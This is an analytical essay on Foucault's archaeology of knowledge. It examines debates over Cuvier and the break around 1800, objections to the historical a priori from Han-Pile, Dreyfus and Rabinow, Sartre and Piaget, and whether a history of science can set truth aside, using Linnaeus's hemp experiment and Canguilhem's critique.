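In a new version of the argument, Foucault said that science began at the level of the species for Classical naturalists. Linnaeus thought that knowing individual varieties was a job for florists. Groups above the species, such as genera and classes, were constructions that naturalists made, well or badly, from the differences between species. For Cuvier, an animal belonged to a class because of how its body was organised, for instance because it had a double heart and lungs, or because its digestive system lay above or below its nervous system. A class was therefore as real as a species, and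 each animal carried its class, order and genus inside it. Darwin could then treat the whole hierarchy as the result of descent from one individual to another. Foucault concluded that Darwin's criticism of species was impossible without Cuvier.

Foucault's best evidence was a dispute around 1830 between Cuvier and his colleague Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire over how to recognise the same organ in different animals. Neither could use Linnaeus's four variables, because the same organ can look very different from one animal to another. The hyoid, a bone in the throat, has five small parts in a human being and nine in a cat. A seal's flipper doesn't have the form of a dog's paw, and some spider monkeys have only the rudiment of a thumb. Cuvier identified organs by their function. Geoffroy objected that a crutch does the work of a leg without being one. He identified organs by their connections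 with neighbouring parts, so that a foot is whatever follows the third segment of the lower limb. The two opponents had given up the same visible criteria and replaced them with different ones. This is what one would expect if the basis of the science had changed, regardless of whose theory was correct.

The botanist Jean-François Leroy doubted that biology began with Cuvier. He said that botanists had recognised genera, and even families such as the umbellifers, before they had a clear idea of species, and that biology had formed gradually since the seventeenth century. Foucault agreed with almost all of this, but he had used "natural history", perhaps arbitrarily, for one way of classifying living beings. By the end of the day Leroy said he understood that Foucault gave "biology" a narrower meaning than biologists do. That settled the misunderstanding, but Foucault's claim that there was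 no biology before Cuvier is much less surprising if it follows partly from a definition.

C. Salomon applied the same claim to Cuvier. Salomon argued that biology studies something that a cork plant, an elephant and a man have in common, and that Cuvier compared relations between organs without looking for it. Cuvier therefore had a concept of living beings but not yet of life, so strictly speaking he had no biology either. Foucault said he found the formulation pleasing but never really answered it. By Salomon's standard, the cell theory of the late 1830s is a better place to put the break.

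Yvette Conry raised the most damaging objection, that Darwin arrived at his theory through ecology and the geographical distribution of species, which owed little to Cuvier, and that some of Cuvier's own followers, such as Pierre Flourens, fought Darwinism. Foucault had a good answer about Flourens, because people can oppose each other's doctrines while relying on the same basic concepts. On the main point, he appealed to the phrase "conditions of existence". Eighteenth-century writers used an animal's surroundings to explain why there was so much variety. Cuvier asked what an animal needs to stay alive, and Darwin asked the same question about the animal's relation to its surroundings. Foucault concluded that Cuvier brought physiology into the classification of living things and Darwin brought ecology into biology, both from the same starting point.

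Camille Limoges, whose lecture Conry had drawn on, said he was very satisfied with this, but perhaps he gave in too easily. If Cuvier and Darwin each started from the idea that living things can fail to live, they had something important in common. It does not follow that Darwin needed Cuvier's anatomy, which was the stronger claim Foucault had made at the start of the session.

Bernard Balan used Cuvier's work to argue for more continuity. Cuvier had announced the end of the old idea that all beings form a single graded chain. Yet when he found that *Clio*, a small swimming mollusc, fitted none of the known groups, he looked for related genera and found two, as if he were filling a gap in the chain. Foucault's reading was that Cuvier was filling out an order and didn't need a link between two others. Cuvier thought that nature has few basic forms but many variations of each, so a form with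 only one genus was probably incomplete. The discovery alone fits either reading, but Foucault's seems better because the two new genera shared *Clio*'s own form, with a free-swimming body, a distinct head and fins.

Balan also proposed the chemist Antoine Lavoisier as the source of the change, because Cuvier was so interested in respiration. Foucault replied that Cuvier wrote about quantities of blood and oxygen without ever measuring them. This is a fair point against Balan, though it makes Cuvier look less modern. Foucault's account of Cuvier rests on the principle that an animal's parts must fit together functionally. Balan noted that Cuvier's successors, Richard Owen in particular, kept this principle only for the study of fossils and preferred Geoffroy's connections in comparative anatomy.

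The historian of medicine Mirko Grmek doubted the whole scheme. He said that Foucault's levels were a logical construction, and that people had thought of all the logically possible solutions early on. He argued that historians should look for the break where the ideas of evolution and genetics began, since these are the solutions biologists now accept. Grmek was asking for the kind of recurrent history that Bachelard recommended.

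Foucault conceded in reply that, if one compares concepts and theories, Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu is closer to Cuvier than to Linnaeus. Cuvier himself had repeatedly said that Jussieu discovered everything. But Jussieu still formed his categories by the same rules as Linnaeus, and Cuvier did not, so two naturalists can have similar concepts on opposite sides of a break. When Grmek suggested that Cuvier represented a transformation and not a revolution, Foucault said he had always avoided the word "revolution" in this context. He also regretted having used names such as Cuvier, Bopp and Ricardo so prominently. He thought one should speak of a "Ricardo transformation" in the way physicists name an effect after somebody, and that it did not matter if the transformation also appeared elsewhere, before or after Ricardo.

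This makes the theory much harder to test. If a critic finds Cuvier's ideas in an earlier author, Foucault can reply that these are only concepts, which may be continuous, or that they are an early instance of the transformation. He did describe some signs of a break. One is that all the objects, concepts and theories of a field change within a few decades, as in medicine between François Boissier de Sauvages and Xavier Bichat. Another is that an older state of knowledge seems to return. He meant these only as places to start looking, but if both sudden change and repetition can suggest a break, it is not obvious what would suggest that there was none. His comparison of Cuvier with Geoffroy is more convincing than his general replies, because there he named the criteria that naturalists had stopped using, and anyone can check whether they had.

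### Wealth and words

Foucault complained in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* that historians of political economy traditionally looked for everything that led up to Ricardo, but Ricardo did have many precursors. William Petty, whom Foucault lists among the founders of the Classical analysis of wealth, wrote in 1662 that if a man can bring an ounce of silver from Peru in the time it takes to produce a bushel of corn, one is the natural price of the other. Petty was already comparing goods by the labour they required. In 1777 the Scottish farmer James Anderson explained rent by differences in the fertility of land, forty years before Ricardo's *Principles*.

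Foucault can deal with both cases. Petty did not use the cost of labour to predict the future of the whole economy. Anderson wrote during the transition that Foucault dates from around 1775, and he thought farmers could keep improving poor soil, so he had no reason to expect growth to stop. Ricardo's gloomy forecast, which matters most to Foucault, was different from their views.

Later economics poses a greater difficulty for Foucault. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons rejected Ricardo's theory of value and explained value by people's wants. He later credited Condillac, one of Foucault's Classical authors, with perhaps the earliest clear statement of the connection between value and usefulness. If economists could return to Condillac's starting point two generations after Ricardo, then economists after 1800 did not all have to begin from labour. Foucault might answer that Jevons, who treated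 wants mathematically, was working by different rules from Condillac. That may be so, but someone would have to show it in detail.

Foucault himself supplied much of the contrary evidence on grammar. He knew that someone had compared Sanskrit and Latin conjugations in 1769, and that historians treated the French Jesuit Gaston-Laurent Cœurdoux as a forerunner of Bopp. At the Cuvier colloquium he recalled philologists telling him that scholars had studied the history of Latin long before 1800. He answered that his subject was instead general grammar, which treated language as such. He also conceded that general grammar arose in the seventeenth century "without much apparent alteration in grammatical tradition", which makes the earlier break hard to demonstrate.

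The change around 1800 is easier to see. In 1786 William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta, told an audience that the verbs and grammatical forms of Sanskrit, Greek and Latin were too alike for the resemblance to be accidental. Thirty years later Bopp was systematically comparing their conjugations. An isolated observation of 1769 had become a method that scholars could apply to other languages. A historian of progress could tell this story just as well, with Cœurdoux and Jones as the early steps. Foucault would add that general grammarians had known of such likenesses but had no particular use for them.

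Counting words in many old books would not be enough to decide between these accounts, because Foucault expects many old words to survive a break. "Character" is a technical term for both Linnaeus and Cuvier, and writers discussed the circulation of money before and after 1800. A count could show when a word became more common or began to appear alongside different words, but someone would still have to read the texts to find out whether naturalists drew different conclusions from it.

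### A tangle of breaks

In 1969 Foucault imagined an impatient reader asking why he had not discussed cosmology, physiology, Leonhard Euler's mathematics or the interpretation of the Bible, any of which might prove him wrong. He answered that he had limited his comparison on purpose. He had described relations between natural history, general grammar and the analysis of wealth, and he didn't expect to find them elsewhere. Finding the same pattern in geometry, mechanics, physiology, Biblical criticism and the study of crystals would count against him, because he would then have described the spirit of an age, which he wanted to avoid. If he had compared grammar with Biblical criticism and the writing of history, he would have found a different network, and a botanist's classification is related to medicine in different ways than it is to grammar.

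Foucault's reply deals with Cardano's cubic equation and many other counter-examples, but it is odd. Finding a pattern from three fields in a fourth would usually strengthen a theory, so the minerals Albury and Oldroyd discuss would partly support his rather than threaten it. The reply also defends only the claim he wished he had made, and the Aristotelians and the mathematicians are still good evidence against the single episteme he proposed in 1966.

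Even with the comparison limited to three fields, Foucault still has to show that they resembled one another closely. General grammar, he said, contains theories of how a sentence links ideas, how names divide up the world, how words first came to designate things and how their meanings shifted. He found counterparts of all four in natural history and in the analysis of wealth, grouped in pairs and connected in the reverse order. He also thought that economic value held a position in the analysis of wealth like that of the character in natural history. These claims are definite enough for specialists to argue about, but an ingenious reader can nearly always construct parallels of this kind, especially if the order is allowed to change.

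Foucault gave up the idea that one event divides all fields at the same moment. He wrote that it "cannot be sustained" and that each field changes at its own speed. In the seventeenth century, natural history and general grammar took their Classical form in little more than twenty-five years. The analysis of wealth took over a century, from Scipion de Grammont to Richard Cantillon, because it depended on trade, coinage and the policies of states. Later, comparative grammar appeared at least half a century before a similar change in the writing of history.

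These figures weaken Foucault's account of the Classical age more than he acknowledged. Cantillon wrote his essay on trade around 1730. If the analysis of wealth was still taking shape then, it had its finished Classical form for only about forty-five years before the next transformation began, around 1775. That is less than a third of the 150 years during which, in his original account, living things, words and wealth all rested on the same foundation. Foucault now called the Classical age a name for "a tangle of continuities and discontinuities", which is probably accurate but very different from an age with one episteme.

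Foucault's strongest case for a sharp break is medicine, which is outside the three fields. He says that between 1790 and 1815 doctors began to look for lesions in particular tissues, gave up ancient categories such as the "constitution", and described tuberculosis as a distinct disease.

Foucault's 1966 thesis holds up best for the break around 1800. Within about fifty years, naturalists stopped relying on the visible criteria that Linnaeus had prescribed, scholars began to compare languages by their grammatical forms, and geologists began to read rocks as a record of the past. A history of separate discoveries gives no reason to expect these changes to coincide, so the coincidence needs explaining. The case for a break around 1650 is much weaker. Some naturalists did drop the legends and emblems that had filled Aldrovandi's pages, but Foucault made this look like a change in all knowledge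 by treating the magicians as typical of the previous century.

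## Can a historical condition explain thought, and what makes it change?

Foucault argued in 1966 that naturalists, grammarians and economists all changed how they worked around 1800 because the historical a priori of each field had changed. This explains the change in their work only if a historical a priori can affect what people write. It also raises the question of what made one historical a priori give way to another. Critics have attacked Foucault on both points, and his defence is better on the first.

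### Fixed and replaceable conditions

Kant thought that the conditions of knowledge never change, so he did not have to explain how one set gives way to another.

Husserl also wanted something permanent, but he looked for it in history. Peters follows his reasoning in *The Origin of Geometry*, a short text that Foucault read and reread after Jacques Derrida translated it into French in 1962. According to Husserl, geometry began with self-evident insights about lines, surfaces and solids. Once people wrote these down, others could build on them, and a result like Pythagoras's theorem no longer depended on anyone thinking of it. But writing also let people learn Euclid's propositions by heart without seeing why they are true, and Husserl thought modern mathematics and physics had come to work this way. To recover the original insights, he proposed to start from the present and vary it freely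 in imagination until he reached what he could not vary. One can imagine people with better or worse ways of measuring, for example, but not a world without bodies that have shapes. These invariants were his historical a priori, and they made Thales, Euclid and Galileo members of one tradition.

Husserl's method could not have given Foucault what he wanted, because it discards whatever the imagination can vary. If botanists relied on different conditions in 1750 and 1850, then the imagination can vary both sets, and the method would discard them. Foucault kept the idea that certain conditions hold a field together, but he had to find them in old books, like any other historical fact. It is not obvious how a fact about what naturalists wrote can also be a condition of their writing it.

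### Han-Pile's objection

Béatrice Han-Pile, a philosopher at the University of Essex, thinks Foucault never solved this problem. Gutting (2003) sets out her argument and answers it in a review of her book *Foucault's Critical Project*.

Foucault himself had described the danger in his account of "man", who is both an object of knowledge and the source of its conditions. If a psychologist discovers how perception works and then uses this fact to decide what human beings can know, the fact has to support the research that established it. Han-Pile argues that Foucault's historical a priori has the same two roles.

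Han-Pile examines what Foucault took the historical a priori to consist of in three of his books. In *The Birth of the Clinic*, he calls it a distribution of the visible and the invisible, which resembles Merleau-Ponty's account of the structures of perception. But he also says that it comes before all perception, which Merleau-Ponty could not have accepted. In *The Order of Things*, on her reconstruction, it is a relation between words and things. This requires things that exist independently of language, which Foucault's later work does not allow. In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, it becomes a plain fact about what people said. Of the many statements that grammar and logic allow, the historical a priori picks out the much smaller number that people could make at the time. Han-Pile objects that Foucault still expects this fact to serve as a condition. She adds that a set of rules for making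 statements would need a second set of rules, and so on for ever.

Gutting does not think the regress is a serious problem. In his view, nobody has shown that rules always need further rules, and Han-Pile herself says that the second set would be identical to the first, so the series would never produce new rules. His main reply is that *The Birth of the Clinic* and *The Order of Things* are works of history. On his reading, Foucault borrowed phrases from various philosophers because they were suggestive, and did not need to provide a theory of what his conditions are made of.

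This is fair to *The Birth of the Clinic*, where Foucault relies little on the historical a priori. It is less convincing for *The Order of Things*, where he uses his conditions to explain, for example, why eighteenth-century naturalists learned more about plants than about animals. A historian can do without a philosophical foundation, but should be able to say how any explanations they offer work.

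### Can regularities regulate themselves?

Han-Pile's main criticism of the 1969 book goes back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who wrote an influential study of Foucault in the early 1980s. Their argument, as Gutting reports it, comes to this:

1. The rules an archaeologist finds either describe a regularity in what people said or prescribe what they should say.
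2. A rule that only describes a regularity cannot produce it.
3. People can follow a prescription only if they are aware of it.
4. The people Foucault studied were not aware of his rules.
5. Therefore his rules are only descriptions and cannot produce what people said.
6. But Foucault needs them to produce it.

Dreyfus and Rabinow concluded that he was left with the "strange notion of regularities which regulate themselves".

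The second premise is true. Kepler's laws describe the orbits of the planets very well, but they do not keep any planet in its orbit.

The third premise is false, because people follow most rules of grammar without being aware of them. Gutting makes this reply, and it is a good one. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", although few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives. They also correct a child who gets it wrong, so the rule is more than a shared habit. Tiisala (2015), in *Keeping It Implicit*, defends Foucault similarly, arguing that his rules can be implicit and still have historical effects. According to *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons*, a review of Tiisala's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he finds support in the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that people's use of concepts depends on rules that often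 remain implicit, but that they can make explicit with the concepts they already have. If so, the first premise is not a problem for Foucault, since an implicit rule can also prescribe.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Linnaeus knew he was using his four variables, because he told other botanists to use them. Buffon could tell when someone broke a rule of natural history, because he complained that Aldrovandi had written legends instead of descriptions. Foucault's claim that nobody formulated the rules fits better for the rules that botanists shared with grammarians and bankers.

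Without the third premise, the fifth step does not follow. But this defence, which compares implicit rules to grammar, works for the historical a priori of a single field and does very little for the episteme of a whole period. English speakers share a grammar because they learn it from one another and correct one another, and naturalists learned to describe plants in much the same way. Botanists did not correct bankers in this way. Implicit rules can therefore explain why naturalists agreed on what to describe, but not why their descriptions should resemble a theory of money.

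The sixth premise requires more than Foucault needs. The rules of chess explain why a bishop always stays on squares of one colour, but not why a player moved it to a particular square. Han-Pile, in *Foucault, Normativity and Critique as a Practice of the Self*, calls questions about what enables something to happen "how possible" questions. The historical a priori of natural history can explain how Linnaeus and Adanson were able to argue about the same plants, and why neither of them looked for signatures, but not why Linnaeus chose to compare stamens.

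### Rules that change with use

Webb thinks Foucault avoided the confusion Han-Pile describes by drawing on the philosophy of mathematics. Near the end of *The Order of Things*, Foucault mentions the task of writing a second critique of pure reason on the basis of "new forms of the mathematical a priori", but says almost nothing more about it there. Webb reads *The Archaeology of Knowledge* as Foucault's attempt to carry out that task.

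Mathematics is a promising model because its rules are not simply facts about what mathematicians do, and yet, if Cavaillès was right, they have a history. Cantor's infinite numbers came out of existing operations and then changed what counted as a number. Kant's conditions come before all experience, so nothing that happens can alter them. Foucault's rules do not come before experience, and they can change. He wrote that they are "caught up in the very things that they connect". Each new statement follows a pattern set by earlier statements and then helps set the pattern for later ones. Usually it reinforces the pattern, but sometimes it disturbs it, and enough disturbances may produce a new one.

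A historical a priori works rather like a footpath across a field. Each person who crosses flattens the grass a little and makes it easier for the next person to follow. The path results from people's walking and also guides it, and there is nothing mysterious about that. An article summarised by Foucault News (2024) uses the image of sediment instead to argue that a historical a priori is not a contradiction in terms.

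If this is what Foucault meant, Han-Pile's objection is much weaker. But a path guides people only because they would rather not walk through long grass, and an old book does not make anybody imitate it. A mathematical proof that breaks the rules fails to prove anything, whereas in botany somebody had to reject bad descriptions or teach students to write good ones. Webb accepts that discourse depends on speakers and institutions, but he denies that Foucault's rules are empirical, because they help to construct experience. His reading is more persuasive without this denial. A historian could then give an ordinary explanation of why a rule lasted, by studying the teachers, gardens and textbooks that kept it in force.

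### Opposed answers to one problem

Krarup (2021), in *Archaeological Methodology*, approaches the question from the disagreements that Foucault found in the texts he studied. On this reading, an archaeologist starts with claims that contradict each other and looks for the problem they all answer. This problem allows the opposed claims to exist side by side, even if nobody at the time stated it in full.

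Krarup traces the method partly to Georges Dumézil, a historian of mythology who helped Foucault get a job in Uppsala in 1955 and who already called his own approach archaeological. Dumézil's model was comparative linguistics. Latin *pater*, *piscis* and *pes* correspond to English *father*, *fish* and *foot*. One pair might be a coincidence, but a series points to a common origin and a regular change from *p* to *f*. German has the same *f* sound in *Vater*, *Fisch* and *Fuß*, so the change must have happened before German and English separated. Linguists can work this out even though no speaker recorded the change.

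Foucault compared opinions instead of sounds. In the first half of the nineteenth century, for example, French reformers argued about whether prisoners should receive wages for their work. Wages might turn them into honest workers, but paying them did not seem like punishment. Krarup takes both sides to be answering the question of how to make large numbers of people both obedient and productive. He finds a precedent in Louis Althusser's reading of Marx. According to Althusser, Marx noticed that economists such as Smith and Ricardo asked about the value of labour as an activity but answered with its market price. They kept running into contradictions because they could not state the problem that separated the two.

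This reading answers Dreyfus and Rabinow's argument well. A shared problem can influence what people write without being a rule they follow, and people usually know, as the prison reformers did, that something is giving them trouble, even if they cannot say exactly what. The reading also agrees with Balibar's account of points of heresy and fits Foucault's treatment of the dispute over John Law's paper money.

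A historian can nearly always invent a problem broad enough to include two opposed opinions. But a problem that any answer would fit explains nothing, so the historian should be able to name some answers that it excludes. A problem that botanists shared with bankers is also harder to find than one that prison reformers shared with each other.

Krarup rejects the common complaint that archaeology cannot account for change, because an archaeologist can locate and describe a change, as Dumézil did with myths. But a full account would also explain why the change happened. Linguists can tell from the series of words that *p* became *f* and roughly when, yet they still disagree about why.

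### Sartre's magic lantern and Piaget's structures

Jean-Paul Sartre made this complaint within months of the publication of *The Order of Things*. He said that Foucault had replaced the cinema with a magic lantern, an early slide projector, so that readers saw a series of still pictures instead of movement. Sartre was more interested in how one picture gave way to the next. In *The 'Death of Man'*, Han-Pile quotes his view that people inherit structures but also go beyond them when they act, creating new ones for those who come after. On this view, a historian who leaves out people's actions cannot explain why structures change.

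Han-Pile argues that Sartre and the Marxist philosopher Roger Garaudy misunderstood Foucault's claim about the death of man. Garaudy took "man" to mean the human person of Christian thought, and Sartre took it to mean a free consciousness, but Foucault meant the historical a priori of the modern human sciences. She is right about this, but the complaint about the magic lantern does not depend on what "man" means, because someone who doubts that free action explains the change from Linnaeus to Cuvier can still ask what explains it.

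The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget objected from the opposite direction in his book *Structuralism* (1968), describing Foucault's work as a structuralism without structures. Piaget thought that a structure must include rules for getting from one of its states to another. The whole numbers form a structure, for example, because adding any two of them gives a third. He had also spent decades studying how children's reasoning develops. A young child typically thinks that water increases when somebody pours it into a taller, narrower glass. Later the child learns that the smaller width makes up for the greater height, and this new way of reasoning grows out of the earlier one. Piaget found no such development in Foucault, where one episteme follows another without growing out of it. He concluded that Foucault's account gives no reason for changes in reason itself.

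Foucault could agree that he had no structures in Piaget's sense, since he denied being a structuralist. The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss, because although he did not have to show that each episteme developed from the one before, as each stage of a child's reasoning does, he had not offered any other account of why it appeared.

### Causes left aside

Foucault first answered that *The Order of Things* covered only what he called horizontal relations, those between fields of knowledge, and not the vertical relations between knowledge and its social, economic and political conditions. *The 'Death of Man'* quotes him as saying that Sartre and Garaudy "want me to talk exclusively about causality".

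Foucault developed this answer in the foreword of 1970, where he wrote that he had been concerned mainly with changes and did not deny them. He was struck by how suddenly and thoroughly some sciences were reorganised, and by how similar changes took place at the same time in very different fields. But he did not know how to explain these changes. Instruments, institutions, events, ideologies and interests clearly all matter in the empirical sciences, but nobody could say how they work together. He found the usual explanations, such as the spirit of the time or the influence of technological and social change, "more magical than effective". So he "left the problem of causes to one side" and described the changes, in the hope that somebody might one day construct a theory of their causes.

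This is a reasonable way to divide the work. Kepler described the planets' orbits almost eighty years before Newton explained them, and Newton needed a good description to do so. However, Foucault claims less in the foreword than he did in the book. In a passage that Peters quotes, he had written in 1966 that the event around 1800 must be analysed minutely but "cannot be 'explained'". He had also made his "deeper rupture" sound like a cause. Peters points out that the book leaves the order of events unclear. A new episteme might change the separate fields, changes in the fields might end the old episteme, or the new episteme might just be those changes taken together. Foucault can leave causes aside only in the last case.

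In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault restated Sartre's charge before answering it. Krarup notes that at least one commentator has mistaken the restatement for a confession. Foucault answered that "change" is too general a word, and he distinguished four levels of it. At the first, somebody makes a new statement, as when a botanist describes an unrecorded plant. At the second, new objects, concepts or ways of speaking appear. At the third, people derive new rules from those already in use, while staying within the same body of knowledge. At the fourth, one discursive formation replaces another. This last kind is the rarest and, for Foucault, the most important, though some objects, concepts and even rules may survive it.

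The four levels explain how naturalists could make discoveries throughout the eighteenth century while still working within natural history, which the image of a still slide obscures. The third level also gives Piaget some of what he wanted, since new rules there develop from old ones. But Sartre had asked how one slide gives way to the next. That change belongs to the fourth level, and Foucault says mainly that it happens in several steps and at different speeds.

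Webb considers the reply that more steps only mean more slides. He answers that this reply assumes an account of a change must show that the change was necessary, and that Foucault was right not to try to show that. But people often explain events without showing that they were necessary. A fire investigator who finds a faulty heater has explained why a house burned down, even though many faulty heaters never start a fire. Sartre could have accepted an explanation of that sort, but Foucault did not give one.

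### Whether power supplied the explanation

By the mid-1970s, Foucault said that he had neglected power. Gutting describes the change as a new version of the historical a priori, in which the main causes lie outside discourse, especially in social relations of power. Foucault called this kind of history *genealogy*, a term he took from Nietzsche.

The change was less abrupt than it looks. The historian Paul Veyne wrote in 1978 that Foucault had studied practice from the start, but had approached it through discourse at a time when French intellectuals were obsessed with linguistics. *The Archaeology of Knowledge* already contains an example of how politics can affect a science. Foucault denies that the French Revolution gave doctors their theories. But governments began to register and supervise the population, raised huge conscript armies and reorganised the hospitals. These changes gave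 doctors new things to study and a new position from which to study them. The example sketches a causal explanation, although Foucault was reluctant to call it one.

Foucault gave a much fuller explanation in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison. The book's best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, so that one guard can see every prisoner and no prisoner can tell whether the guard is watching. Foucault saw it as one solution to a general problem of controlling many people cheaply and thoroughly while making them more productive. He argued that this problem had become urgent because the population was growing, schools, hospitals and armies had far more people to manage, and production was expanding. Officials then watched and examined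 people one by one, building up records that criminology and much of psychology could use.

Krarup denies that this was a new method, because Foucault was still looking for a problem behind different answers, as he had in his book on madness. That is true of how he analysed the Panopticon, but he also added population growth, which helps to explain why people faced the problem of discipline at all. *The Order of Things* has no similar explanation of why people faced the problem of how to classify plants.

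Han-Pile thinks the new approach has a version of the old fault. As Gutting summarises her, power sometimes becomes a metaphysical entity that determines every possible form of knowledge. Gutting answers that Foucault was suggesting useful ways to think about particular cases, not defining power. The article in Foucault News similarly treats his assumptions about power as contingent features of his analysis. This seems the best way to read him, but it means that each explanation needs its own evidence. The success of his explanation of prisons, for example, does not show that power also changed botany.

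Foucault did not give up his earlier concept of the historical a priori. Han-Pile and Pile (2005), in *The Analytic of Finitude and the History of Subjectivity*, observe that it receded during his genealogical period and then returned. In one of his last texts, he again wrote of "the historical a priori of a possible experience".

Foucault never went back to explain the changes he had described in 1966. A historian could find plenty of causes. The revolutionary government turned the royal garden in Paris into a national museum in 1793, and Cuvier did his dissections there. British rule in India gave European scholars much better access to Sanskrit. Ricardo worked out his theory of rent while Parliament was debating duties on imported grain. Politics and power played a part in all three cases, and the wars and revolutions of the period might explain why the changes happened within a few decades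 of one another. But causes as different as a museum, an empire and a dispute about grain give no reason to expect that naturalists, philologists and economists would all turn from visible surfaces to something hidden, which was the similarity that had first impressed Foucault.

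## Can a history of knowledge set truth aside?

The museum in Paris helps explain how Cuvier came to classify animals by their internal organs, but it doesn't show whether he was right. Foucault wanted to describe the knowledge of a period without deciding how much of it was true. Some critics think this leaves out something essential about science, while others think it makes Foucault's own books impossible to believe. These critics sometimes attack different views, because his remarks about truth support at least three.

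### Bracketing, parity and relativism

The most modest view is bracketing, which leaves truth out of the description. A historian of printing does much the same when she describes how printers produced almanacs but doesn't check whether the weather forecasts in them were right. The preface's phrase about knowledge apart from its "rational value" fits this view. So does the foreword of 1970, where Foucault says he wants to reveal rules that belong to scientific discourse "instead of disputing its validity".

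Foucault stated his position most clearly at the 1969 colloquium on Cuvier. Macherey (2016), in *Subjetividad y normativa en Canguilhem y Foucault*, quotes him distinguishing between what is true or false in a scientific text and what transforms the way a science works. Foucault added that such a transformation can take shape in scientifically false propositions. Cuvier's belief in fixed species is the obvious example. Foucault could hardly have said this if he thought that no proposition is really false.

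A bolder view, which one might call parity, is that no episteme is nearer the truth than any other. The best evidence that Foucault held it is his comment in the preface on the change around 1800, "Not that reason made any progress". What changed, he says, was the way in which things existed and were ordered. A charitable reading leaves room for later advances. But if he means that knowledge came no closer to the truth, he has stopped bracketing truth and is comparing two periods by the standard he promised to leave out. A history that sets truth aside cannot establish that two periods were equally close to it.

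Foucault's history of madness supports parity for a single field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the nineteenth-century idea of madness as an illness was not clearly better than earlier ideas, such as the Renaissance belief that the mad were in contact with mysterious forces of cosmic tragedy. He compared these ideas and gave reasons for his view, but *The Order of Things* offers no such comparison for botany or economics. To establish parity there, he would have needed a way to measure closeness to the truth and evidence that Cuvier's anatomy was no closer to it than Aldrovandi's legends.

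Relativism about truth goes further and holds that truth exists only within an episteme. Sabot (2009), in *Archéologie du savoir et histoire des sciences*, quotes an interview in which Foucault said he had been struck by Nietzsche's view that nobody can measure the rationality of a science by the truth it produces, because truth is itself part of the history of discourse and resembles an effect internal to it. Foucault was reporting Nietzsche's view, though with obvious sympathy. Sabot makes it the programme of archaeology as a whole, which becomes a "history of truth" in which each period's arrangement of knowledge determines the criteria by which people accept a discourse as scientific.

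However, people can change their criteria for accepting something as true without changing what is true. When courts began to admit fingerprints as evidence, they changed how a prosecutor could prove guilt, but not who was guilty. Foucault seems to have known this. In *Truth and Power* he explained that by "truth" he meant the rules by which people separate the true from the false and give power to what they call true, not the truths they discover and accept. Truth in that sense has a history, but relativism does not follow from it.

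The three views are easy to confuse because a relativist also accepts parity: if there is no truth outside the epistemes, no episteme can be nearer to it than another. Bracketing supports neither parity nor relativism, which are bolder views, because a historian who has not considered whether Linnaeus was right cannot tell how close he came to the truth.

### The sexes of hemp

Hemp has two kinds of plant, and only one bears seed. English farmers called the seed-bearing plants "carl" hemp, from an old word for a man, and the slighter ones "fimble", from a Dutch word for female. They assigned the sexes by likeness, and the coarser plant looked more like a man. Renaissance herbalists distinguished male and female ferns and peonies in a similar way.

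Eighteenth-century botanists reversed the names "male" and "female" for hemp plants. In an essay of 1760, Linnaeus described growing hemp in two pots. He left all the plants in the first pot, but removed those with stamens from the second as soon as he could recognise them. Only the plants in the first pot produced ripe seed. He concluded that the plants with stamens are male, and that the others need their pollen to produce seed.

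To say this, a botanist had to identify a plant's sex by its stamens and pistils instead of its general resemblance to a man or a woman. Foucault studied this kind of condition, but it does not make the claim true. About twenty years later, the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani reported that female hemp kept away from any male still produced fertile seed. He examined the same organs as Linnaeus and did the same sort of experiment, but he was wrong, probably because a female hemp plant sometimes grows a few stamens of its own. The rules the two men shared could not settle the matter, so other botanists had to grow more plants.

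The truth of the claim also cannot by itself explain why botanists began to state it when they did. Hemp needed pollen in 1560 just as it did in 1760, and growers had been dusting date palms with pollen since antiquity. Historians who say that people finally saw the truth about plants still have to explain what had changed.

But the truth does help explain what happened next. Linnaeus's second pot gave no seed because hemp needs pollen. For the same reason, botanists who carefully repeated the experiment kept getting his result, and his claim outlived the natural history in which he made it. A historian who sets truth aside can explain how the question arose, but will have trouble explaining why one answer lasted and the other did not.

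Foucault came close to this distinction when he borrowed a phrase from Canguilhem. In a 1964 lecture, which Macherey discusses, Canguilhem said that Galileo was "in the true" when he rejected Earth-centred astronomy. Galileo did not have all the proofs, which only became available with Newton's mechanics, so being in the true is not the same as always telling the truth. In his 1970 inaugural lecture, known in English as *The Discourse on Language*, Foucault said that Gregor Mendel told the truth about heredity but was not "in the true" of the biology of his time, because his objects and methods had no place in it. Matthias Schleiden, who had denied some thirty years earlier that plants have sexes, was wrong but followed the accepted rules.

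Canguilhem and Foucault mean different things by "in the true." Saying that Galileo was in the true, in Canguilhem's sense, requires knowing what Newton later established. For Foucault, a scientist is in the true when following the rules of the science of the day, even if mistaken, as Spallanzani was about hemp. The example of Mendel also counts strongly against reading Foucault as a relativist. If truth existed only within an episteme, Mendel could not have told the truth in the 1860s to biologists who had no place for it. A relativist would have to say that his laws became true around 1900, when biologists took them up.

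### Canguilhem's objection

Canguilhem reviewed *The Order of Things* in 1967, during the quarrel over the death of man. His review, which appeared in English as *The death of man, or exhaustion of the cogito?* (Canguilhem, 2012), mostly defends the book. According to Macherey, Canguilhem even suggested that Foucault might do for the human sciences what Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* had done for the natural sciences. But Canguilhem also remarked that no philosophy of the day was "less normative" than Foucault's, and asked whether anyone can understand what is specific to theoretical knowledge without referring to some norm.

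He pointed out that some knowledge survives a change of episteme. Einstein did not refute Newton the way Darwin refuted Buffon, because physicists could still use Newton's mechanics as a very good approximation, while biologists had no such use for Buffon's theory of how living things form. A historian who describes both changes in the same neutral terms, as one set of rules replacing another, will miss this difference.

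The contrast between physics and natural history is a little too neat. Buffon proposed that two animals belong to the same species if they can go on producing fertile offspring together, and many biologists still use a version of this test. Physicists, however, have abandoned Newton's absolute time. In both fields, a theory can have some parts that last and others that don't. This strengthens Canguilhem's objection, because the difference he noticed then appears in all the fields Foucault studied and isn't just a reason to treat physics separately.

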